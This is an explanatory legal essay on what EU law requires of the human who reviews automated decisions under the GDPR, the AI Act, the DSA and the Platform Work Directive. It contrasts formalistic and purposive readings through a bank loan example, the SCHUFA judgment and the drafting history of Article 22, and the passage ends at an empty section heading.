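# Human Review of Automated Decisions in EU Law: Formalistic and Purposive Readings under the GDPR, the AI Act and the DSA

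## Where EU law requires a person, and two ways to read the requirement

Several EU laws require a person to take part in decisions that software makes or prepares, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. The laws describe the person's role briefly and leave much of it undefined, so lawyers disagree about what the person has to do.

A bank uses software to score loan applicants. The software rates one applicant as a bad risk and recommends refusal. An employee sees the score and the recommendation, clicks "confirm" after a few seconds, and the bank sends the refusal. Did a person take part in that decision in the sense the law requires?

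On a formalistic reading, the bank met the requirement, because the employee held the role that the law requires and signed off the decision. How long she looked, and at what, is up to the bank. On a purposive reading, which EU lawyers also call teleological, the bank meets the requirement only if her involvement can serve the purpose of having a person there, such as catching errors or giving the applicant someone to argue with. That depends on whether she could see the data behind the score, whether she would have noticed if the software had confused the applicant with a namesake who defaulted on a mortgage, and whether the bank allowed her to lend despite the score. Her few seconds of review suggest that she would have noticed very little, but they do not prove it, since some applications are hopeless at a glance.

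### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Its goals, set out in Article 1, are to protect people's fundamental rights, in particular the right to the protection of their data, and to let personal data move freely within the Union. According to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the law covers the private sector and most of the public sector, while a separate directive deals with law enforcement. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, which in the loan example is the bank.

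The AI Act, in force since August 2024, governs the sale and use of AI systems in the EU. Its purpose under Article 1 is to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The provider and the deployer are the most important roles under the Act, although it also binds importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses it. If the bank buys its scoring software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own software can be both.

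The Act's human oversight rule applies only to high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) describes the two lists that define this category. Annex I covers certain products, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Annex III covers uses such as education, employment, access to essential services and credit scoring. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including those for AI in credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The oversight rule will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Until the rule applies to the bank's credit scoring in December 2027, the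 GDPR governs the employee's click.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, governs intermediary services, which are businesses that transmit, temporarily store or host information supplied by their users. Article 1 aims for a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that facilitates innovation and protects fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The Act binds any such business that offers its services in the EU, wherever it is established. Its requirement to involve a person applies more narrowly, to online platforms. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives social media and marketplaces as examples. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or balance sheet total are generally exempt, unless the Commission has designated the platform as very large. Under the DSA, the counterpart of the refused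 loan applicant is a user whose post a platform's software has taken down.

Each of the three laws has several goals, which complicates a purposive reading. All three also serve the internal market, and two of them mention innovation. A bank could argue that requiring slow, expert review of every loan refusal defeats those aims. Individual provisions have more definite purposes. Article 14 of the AI Act is expressly meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Court of Justice has identified a purpose for Article 22 of the GDPR. The result of a purposive reading therefore depends heavily on whether a lawyer starts from the goals of the whole law or the goal of the provision.

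### Three points at which a person may enter

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns human involvement before a decision takes effect. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a bank employee has to click to confirm the refusal, the decision may fall outside Article 22, so it matters a great deal to the bank whether that click counts as human involvement.

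The ban does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22 requires the controller to offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a chance to contest the decision. Human intervention means that the applicant can have a person look at what the software decided, so Article 22 provides for human involvement after the decision as well as before it.

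A person may also be involved while a system runs, which Article 14 of the AI Act calls human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They need not focus on any one applicant. For example, an overseer at the bank might notice that refusals in one postal district had doubled overnight and halt the scoring until someone found out why.

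Finally, a person may become involved after someone complains. Under Article 20 of the DSA, platforms must give users at least six months to file a free complaint against decisions such as removing a post, suspending an account or cutting off its advertising income. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Human review is the general term for a person's examination of an individual automated decision, before or after it takes effect.

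Legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto compare the same three provisions in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). Because the DSA requires a person at the complaint stage, they infer that companies may automate everything before it.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed changing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. An early draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the move. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and talks with the Parliament come next.

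### How the Court of Justice reads legislation

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what these provisions mean. *Interpretation of EU Law* (Max-EuP 2012), an encyclopedia entry, notes that EU law has no equivalent of the Vienna Convention's written rules for interpreting international treaties. The Court has developed its methods case by case, and it looks mainly at a text's wording, context and purpose, and only rarely at its history. *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (2013), by Koen Lenaerts, one of the Court's judges, and José Gutiérrez-Fons, gives a fuller account.

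*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, is an example of the method applied to credit scoring. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, the agency told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The Court had to decide whether producing a score that lenders relied on heavily could itself be a "decision" under Article 22. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low.

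The Court first recalled that interpretation must take account of a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. On wording, it noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that recital 71 uses the term broadly enough to include a "measure", so a calculated score could qualify. For context, it considered the limited exceptions, the safeguards attached to them, and the duty to give people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. It found that the purpose of all these rules was to protect individuals against the particular risks of automated processing, including error and discrimination.

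The Court held that the score was itself a decision where the lender draws strongly on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, and the score as mere preparation, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally does not know how the score was calculated. The Court saw this as a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

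That last step reflects a preference found throughout the Court's case law, often called *effet utile*. When a provision can be read in several ways, the Court favours a reading that keeps the provision effective. In *Land de Sarre* (1988), a dispute over the French nuclear plant at Cattenom, the Euratom Treaty required France to send the Commission its plans for disposing of radioactive waste, so that the Commission could give an opinion on the danger to neighbouring countries. The treaty did not specify whether the plans had to arrive before France authorised the discharges. The Court held that they did, because an opinion could hardly influence a decision that had already been made. The preference also has a practical basis, since EU legislation exists in 24 equally authentic languages whose wording does not always match, and a rule gives no protection if companies can avoid it by rearranging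 the steps of a process.

The method has limits. In *European Central Bank v Germany* (2005), a case about tax refunds, the Court held that context and purpose cannot deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. This rule rests on the principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to work out from a law what they must do. The principle matters especially where mistakes are expensive, and a breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the SCHUFA case, the Court first found that the word "decision" was wide enough and only then used context and purpose to confirm the wide meaning, so it did not set purpose against text.

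Scholars disagree about how far purpose drives the Court. The review essay *Four Recent Takes on the Legal Reasoning of the ECJ* (2015) observes that critics often accuse the Court of interpreting creatively and paying too much attention to purpose. Davor Petrić, who teaches EU law in Zagreb, considers "a teleological court" a misleading label and proposes "a contextualist court" instead. On either description, a lawyer who argues about human involvement before this Court needs to argue from both the wording and the purpose. Much will depend on how open to interpretation "solely" is in the GDPR, "effectively" in the AI Act and "supervision" in the DSA.

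### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and the ground between the readings

Two common concerns about having a human in the loop are rubber-stamping, which is approving a system's outputs without examining them, and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it.

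The terms overlap, but the problems they describe need different remedies. An employee with four hundred files to clear by the evening may rubber-stamp them despite distrusting the software. Another may read every page of a file and still persuade herself that the score is right. More time would help the first employee but might not help the second.

Two figures describe how well a reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the bank's software scores 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 of the errors has a detection rate of 30%. If she also changes 45 of the 900 correct scores, her false override rate is only 5%, but the bank ends up with 115 wrong scores. A reviewer who confirmed every score would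 have a rate of zero on both measures and leave the bank with 100 wrong scores. A purposive reader therefore cannot judge reviewers only by how often they disagree with the software.

The two readings are best seen as the ends of a range. A regulator looking at the loan refusal could accept a click from any employee. It could instead require that the employee have the authority to grant the loan despite the score, that she open the file, or that the bank produce figures showing that its reviewers correct mistakes. Each demand goes further than the one before, and a lawyer may accept the requirement of authority but reject the demand for figures as something the legislator never wrote. The same lawyer may also read one of the three laws more strictly than another, since their wording differs.

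"Formalistic" is mostly a critics' word. Schwemer and Koivisto use it in their Verfassungsblog post for safeguards that risk offering the appearance of oversight without the substance, and they warn that the people involved can become "mere rubber stampers". They criticize the design of the laws as much as anyone's interpretation of them. A lawyer defending the bank would instead call her argument a literal reading of "solely", and would add that a bank needs to know in advance which clicks count as human involvement.

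## Arguments for each reading

### The formalistic case

Few authors defend the formalistic reading by name, so the case for it has to draw on scholarship and case law on legal certainty, industry submissions on the Digital Omnibus, and the wording legislators chose. Some of the most useful material comes from authors who reject the reading.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee has to confirm a refusal before it is sent, the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing in the ordinary sense of the word. The article sets no minimum time for the review and no standard of attention. By contrast, the DSA requires "appropriately qualified staff", and the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A literal reader infers that legislators deliberately left such words out of the GDPR, and can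 also cite the Court's rule that purpose cannot deprive clear wording of all effect.

Two points weaken this inference. The GDPR is the oldest of the three laws, so legislators may simply have been more careful when they drafted the later two. The GDPR's full phrase is also "based solely on", and if an employee confirms a refusal without reading it, the refusal is still based only on the score. The qualifiers in the AI Act and the DSA count against a formalistic reading of those laws.

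Predictability is a better argument for the formalistic reading. If a bank asks its lawyer whether twenty seconds of review per loan file is enough, the lawyer can say yes on a formalistic reading, whereas on a purposive reading the answer depends on the file, the employee and how a court later judges the review. The Polish legal scholar Martyna Kaczmarczyk, a critic of nominal oversight, provides good evidence for this argument. Her *Iluzja kontroli* ("Illusion of control", 2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains precise criteria for deciding when human involvement is effective, and she wants legislators to write them. A formalist can agree and add that, until they do, no authority should fine a bank for missing an unwritten standard. Fines can be very large. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems (Simet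 and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

Industry groups have pressed the same point in the debate on the Digital Omnibus. FEDIL (2026), Luxembourg's industry federation, wrote that businesses need "clarity and predictability" to innovate and invest. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for "essential clarifications on automated decision-making" in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026). The Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2025) welcomed the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 and wanted the threshold in the SCHUFA judgment clarified as well. These submissions show that firms want certainty, which a demanding rule could also provide. Lewiatan also favoured allowing automation under safeguards, which would give a bank less reason to have an employee click to confirm automated decisions. EDRi (2026) fears that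 the same proposal could have the opposite effect, making automation the default in employment and credit and human intervention "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard".

A formalistic rule is also easier to enforce than a purposive one. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the human a tempting target for regulators, partly because the human is an "identifiable entity". An inspector can check the bank's log to see whether a named employee confirmed each refusal. To find out whether she examined the files, the inspector would have to watch her work, or slip in files with known errors and count how many she caught. An authority with a small staff can check many more logs than it can run tests like these. Crootof and colleagues intend their remark as a warning, since the feature that is easiest to inspect may have little to do with whether the system works.

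Human review is also expensive. As Crootof and colleagues observe, people are slow to train, slow to act, and liable to get tired and bored. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and its software gets 2,000 of them wrong. Reviewing each file for ten minutes would take nearly 17,000 hours, the work of about ten full-time employees. If they cost the bank €600,000 and catch 30% of the errors, each of the 600 corrections costs €1,000. That may be worth paying for a mortgage, but hardly for a €300 overdraft. If the reviewers also wrongly overrode 1% of the correct decisions, they would add 980 errors, more than they corrected. Reviewers who adjust every decision to individual circumstances can also undermine the software's ability to treat like cases alike, which is one of its merits.

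A formalist might argue that these invented figures, though only illustrative, show why more review cannot be the whole answer. But a three-second click also costs money and corrects almost nothing, so the cost argument supports careful review of fewer files at least as well as superficial review of all of them.

The last argument concerns responsibility. Some people fear that organisations will hand difficult decisions to software to avoid answering for them. A reviewer's signature prevents that, because someone can be asked why she refused a loan. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But a formalistic reading lets the bank decide whether she has them, so the argument works only for reviewers whom a purposive reading would also accept.

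### The purposive case

If any human click takes a decision outside Article 22, a bank can avoid the article by paying one junior employee to approve its automated decisions, and refused applicants lose the article's safeguards. The rule would then bind only firms that had not added this step. The Court of Justice showed in the SCHUFA judgment that it takes circumvention seriously, so this is the argument most likely to persuade it.

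The incentive also exists outside the GDPR. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. When a human is involved in a decision, the applicant keeps her general GDPR rights, such as access to her data and correction of mistakes in it, but loses the protection specific to automated decisions, including the right to have a person look at the refusal. The paper therefore goes too far in suggesting that such decisions have no GDPR protection at all.

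Kaczmarczyk describes how review in credit scoring can become nominal even when the bank is not trying to evade the law. An analyst formally verifies the software's recommendation before the bank decides, but time pressure encourages her to accept it. The model may be too complex for her to interpret, and trade secrecy can hide its workings from both her and the customer. Her role becomes a formality, which Kaczmarczyk calls an "illusion of control". The bank can then cite the analyst's presence to deny responsibility for automated processing, so the safeguard leaves the applicant worse off. Kaczmarczyk relies on legal analysis and earlier research about automation, and did not observe analysts at work, so her account explains why rubber-stamping is likely but does not measure how common it is.

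Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, the figure was 44%, according to Crootof and colleagues. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. The evidence complicates both readings, because human involvement seems to have helped a good deal, but a state that required only a person's presence would still have wrongly accused people in nearly half of the reviewed cases. After a class action, Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

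A promise of human review can reassure the public more than it should. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible. They draw on Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, who argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems and let agencies avoid accountability for the harm. If he is right, nominal review is worse than admitting that the decision is automatic, because the admission would at least encourage people to scrutinise the software.

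The reviewer can also suffer, by taking the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one of her main cases. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Two days earlier, workers had mistakenly left the valves for the backup supply closed, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining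 emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored clogged filters for weeks, and the regulators who had tolerated poor maintenance.

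The loan employee could find herself in a similar position on a smaller scale. If her screen shows only a score, she cannot see that the software has confused the applicant with a namesake, yet the log records that she approved the refusal. The analogy is imperfect because a GDPR fine falls on the bank as controller, while she is more likely to face a reprimand or dismissal. The consequences were graver in 2017, when the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Its captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

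### Which purpose?

A purposive reader has to identify the human reviewer's purpose, which legislators rarely state. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can play, without claiming that the list is complete. The examples in the table apply these roles to the loan decision.

| Role | What the person does | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes wrong, ill-fitting or biased outputs | An analyst spots the namesake's default before the refusal goes out |
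| Resilience | Takes over or stops a failing system | An operator halts scoring when refusals suddenly double |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | An adviser explains the refusal |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person | Someone hears her out |
| Accountability | Bears liability or blame | A manager answers for the bank's refusals |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about automation | An employee's name appears on the form |
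| Friction | Slows the process down | A required approval prevents thousands of refusals in one minute |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | The bank retains a loan officer |
| Interface | Connects the system to its users | A clerk helps the applicant enter her income |

One person can fill several of these roles, but often not very well, so a bank that hires only one kind of reviewer will probably leave some of these needs unmet. To catch the namesake, the bank needs someone with access to the data to review the case before the refusal goes out. An applicant who wants a hearing needs a reviewer after the refusal, preferably a good listener, who may know little about statistics. Bias is harder still to catch. An analyst can't discover from a single refusal that the software rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men, so someone has to compare thousands of files.

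The corrective role covers several tasks. Crootof and colleagues distinguish factual mistakes from outputs that are sound in general but unsuitable in a particular case. Their example is software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this. A third task is to correct results that are statistically accurate on the training data but reproduce a bias that society rejects. Someone who measures reviewers only by how well they predict defaults would count this correction as an error.

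Some of the roles require only that a human be present: a "warm body" needs only to keep the job, and a "stand-in" needs only to be there. If Article 22 aimed at either, the formalistic and purposive readings would give the same answer, and the bank's click would satisfy both. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, but that describes how organisations use people, and a purposive reading depends on the aim of the provision. None of the three EU laws presents its human requirement as a way to save jobs. The Court connects Article 22 with error and discrimination, and the article's own safeguards let people express a view and contest the decision. These sources rule out some roles, but lawyers can still argue over whether the aim is correction, justification, dignity or accountability.

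The argument from dignity is the most contested of these. Its strong form is that a human decision-maker shows respect merely by being human. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traces Europe's rules on automated decisions to a fear that people's "data shadows" will displace the people themselves. The weaker form is that a person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the applicant's circumstances or giving her a chance to object. Only the strong form could justify a nominal reviewer, and even then, a reviewer who clicks without reading the applicant's name seems to show her little respect.

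### When the software makes fewer mistakes

The purposive reading is hardest to defend when the software is more accurate than its reviewers. Suppose the bank shows that its software misjudges 2% of applicants and its best analysts misjudge 5%. Unless an analyst can tell which scores are wrong, she will tend to make results worse by overriding them. This assumption is realistic, since Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which adding a person to the better-performing AI made results worse. A lawyer who cared only about correct decisions would want the analyst to confirm nearly every score, and so would reach the formalist's result from the opposite starting point. He might even want to remove her from the process. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed banning human involvement where it would reduce the benefits of automation and risk adding error and bias.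 Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban when they wrote in 2023.

An EU court could not fully accept this argument, because the DSA's rule on complaints and the AI Act's rule on oversight both require a person. Judges cannot use purpose to override clear wording, whether to add a requirement or to remove one that the text expressly imposes. Accuracy can still influence how often a reviewer should intervene, and it matters a great deal to legislators considering whether to require a person at all.

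A low average error rate can also hide the cases in which a person would help. Software tends to do worse on cases that were rare in its training data, so it may misjudge an applicant with an unusual history. Kaczmarczyk suggests involving people only where the risk is high or the model's confidence is low, instead of having them routinely approve every decision. This would save much of the money in the earlier example. It would not catch every mistake, because the software's confidence may be high even when it has confused two people with the same name.

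In their Verfassungsblog post, Schwemer and Koivisto extend the criticism beyond individual cases. They argue that EU technology law rests on a naive "human exceptionalism", under which legislators trust fellow humans, whose mistakes are familiar, and treat machines as unknowable. They worry that the law will entrench bad practices because they are human and ignore improvements that well-designed automation could bring. They also find the AI Act unrealistic because it presumes that overseers have almost superhuman abilities to monitor, interpret and intervene. They ask what the benchmark for human involvement should be, and mention error rates as one possibility without endorsing it. They also question whether a person's mere presence creates accountability or only symbolises it.

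The criticism is fair in that a legislator who requires human involvement because people decide better should check that they do. But defenders of human involvement need not believe that people decide better. An applicant may want to tell the bank that she started a new job on Monday, or that the debt in her file belonged to a former husband's company. Software can consider such facts only if someone designed it to receive them, whereas a person can listen to an argument nobody expected and decide whether it should change the result. This argument for contestability holds even if the software is right 98% of the time, because the applicant does not know whether her decision is one of the errors until somebody has heard her.

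A second reply appeals to dignity, and scholars are less united on it. Bygrave argues that letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats her as an object, however accurate the machine is. Crootof and colleagues note that another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, has called that view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Experiments can show how people react to automated decisions, but they cannot settle this disagreement. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, but that their judgment depended far more on whether the data had been collected for that decision or compiled by a third party. Perceived legitimacy is a risky goal, because a reviewer could increase it by inventing plausible reasons after the fact, without helping anyone.

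Under both replies, the employee who confirms refusals before they go out has little to do. Contestability requires someone to be available after the decision, with time to listen and the power to change it. A bank might therefore serve this purpose better by leaving its scoring fully automatic and assigning its ten employees to handle complaints. Bygrave would object, because he thinks the wrong occurs when the machine decides. The arrangement would also give no protection to an applicant who never complains, perhaps because she assumes the computer is right.

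### Writing the conditions into the law

Legislators could settle part of this dispute by specifying what they expect of the reviewer. Kaczmarczyk proposes requiring that the reviewer have the competence to assess the system, the information to understand its decision, and real power to change the result. She would add measurable criteria, such as how often reviewers intervene, the quality of their decisions and how well they understand the system. The frequency of intervention is a doubtful measure on its own, since a high rate can result from either alert reviewers or bad software. Crootof and colleagues similarly want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

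The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, already sets conditions of this kind for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU do such work, and the companies use software to assign tasks, set pay and close accounts. Mistakes in closing accounts appear to be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from outside the EU, but they help explain why a legislator would want a person involved.

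Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to employ enough people to supervise these systems. These supervisors must have the competence, training and authority the job requires, including authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, together with workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repetition, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

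Article 11 lets the worker challenge a decision. Suppose an app suspends a courier for fraud because he took a long detour. The platform must give him written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. He can also demand an explanation and talk to a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority for the task. If he requests a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the suspension violated his rights, the platform must reverse it within two weeks of the decision or, if that is impossible, compensate him. Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these articles and can impose fines up to the GDPR's ceiling.

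Much of this should appeal to a formalist, because a platform can know in advance whether it has trained its reviewers, and an inspector can check training records, employment contracts, software permissions and the dates on letters. A purposive reader can see that the conditions address real causes of rubber-stamping. A reviewer has no reason to read the file if she cannot override the software, and she has a strong reason to approve its decisions if she expects to lose her job for overriding them. The protection from dismissal also reduces the danger of a moral crumple zone, although it covers only her work as an overseer and would not stop the press from blaming her.

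Article 10 does not expressly give overseers access to the information behind a decision, which is one of Kaczmarczyk's three conditions. Its only limit on the number of cases per person is the duty to provide sufficient staff. The required evaluation covers the effects on workers, so a platform could complete it without measuring its reviewers' detection rate, and reviewers who are trained, protected and fully authorised can still approve every decision.

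Article 10 requires competence, training and authority from those who oversee and evaluate the systems, but for the most serious decisions, such as suspension or termination, it requires only that a "human being" take them. A platform's lawyer could argue that any employee qualifies, since the legislators required more elsewhere in the same article. The courier's lawyer would answer that confirming a decision is different from taking one. The law was supposed to settle the dispute between the two readings but leaves it open, although it gives the courier better arguments and detailed rights under Article 11.

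These provisions have yet to take effect for most platform workers. A directive requires each member state to pass national rules, and until a state does so, a worker there generally has no claim under the directive against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and all but four states missed it (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026). The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, a separate matter from human review.

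Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and France's labour minister had said France would be late. In Germany the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had called on the government to present a bill in time, according to Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026). On the day of the deadline the Commission's executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Court of Justice can fine states that delay, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin who loses his account because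 of an algorithm's decision has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not mention competence, training or authority.

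## GDPR: when a person's involvement takes a decision outside the ban

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. A controller can therefore avoid the article by showing that one condition is not met. A bank that refuses a loan can hardly deny that it made a decision or that the refusal matters to the applicant. It will therefore argue that the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing because an employee clicked "confirm".

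If the argument succeeds, the applicant has only her general GDPR rights, without the special information about automated decisions or the review on request under Article 22(3). She would also find it hard to check the bank's account. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) point out in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that no individual right lets people find out about the human who supposedly took part. The special information duties apply only if a decision is solely automated, so she would need to know that it was before she could demand the information that might reveal it.

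Cancelling a contract or denying a housing benefit clearly meets the condition about effects, because each has legal effects. To decide whether other effects are similarly significant, courts look at the circumstances. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* reports that, in cases about ride-hailing apps, the Amsterdam District Court considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effect was temporary, whether it influenced drivers' conduct or choices, and how much money was at stake.

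### Why one click might be enough

The word "solely" sets the highest possible threshold. A decision that rests 99% on software and 1% on a person does not rest solely on software, so a lawyer can argue that the smallest human contribution, even one click, takes it outside the article and removes the protection. The French and German texts do not help the applicant, since they use the equally strict "exclusivement" and "ausschließlich".

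Lazcoz and de Hert reply that if the law accepts so little human involvement, the whole mechanism "falls flat on its face". They cite the EU law scholar Maja Brkan, who rejects what she calls a "formalistic interpretation" because it would leave the power to decide with the machine. Neither objection directly addresses the textual point, and the history of the wording partly supports each side.

### From "sole basis" to "solely"

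The phrase goes back to Article 2 of the French data protection law of January 1978, which covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all, while a public authority or private company only had to avoid using the profile as the "seul fondement", or sole basis. A formalist can infer that legislators already understood the difference between a basis and the sole basis, and deliberately gave companies the more lenient rule. But the French wording is also about what a decision rests on, and a refusal may rest only on a profile even though an employee signed it.

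The European Commission adopted the "sole basis" formula in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. In the explanatory memorandum to its amended proposal of 1992, it warned that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and incontrovertible, so "a human decision-maker may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate his responsibilities. Software could assist a decision, the Commission wrote, but "human judgment must have its place". These passages are a problem for a formalistic reading because they show that the Commission was already worried about decisions in which a person takes part but defers to the machine. Lazcoz and de Hert rely on this preparatory work to argue that human intervention exists partly to keep controllers responsible for their own decisions.

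Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or conduct. It had little effect. Lazcoz and de Hert recount that authorities seldom enforced it and companies could easily get around it. In 2014, in an earlier dispute about SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a score was not an automated decision if it was only the basis for a person's final decision. Some scholars took this as a sign that courts would accept nominal human involvement.

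When the EU was replacing the directive with the GDPR, the European Parliament wanted a wider rule. Under its March 2014 position, profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment. The regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2016 omits the words "or predominantly".

Formalists have a good argument that a court should not restore the wider phrase by interpretation, because the legislators considered it and chose the narrower one. If software does most of the work and a person contributes something real, the decision falls outside Article 22, even if that result is uncomfortable. The deletion is much weaker evidence about cases where the person contributes nothing. When an employee confirms a refusal without reading it, the software has done all the work, so "solely"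 already covers the case. No recital explains the deletion, and the Court of Justice rarely gives drafting history much weight.

The history therefore supports a reading between the two extremes. It counts against bringing every software-led decision under Article 22, but leaves room for a test of whether the person made any real contribution.

### The data protection authorities' test

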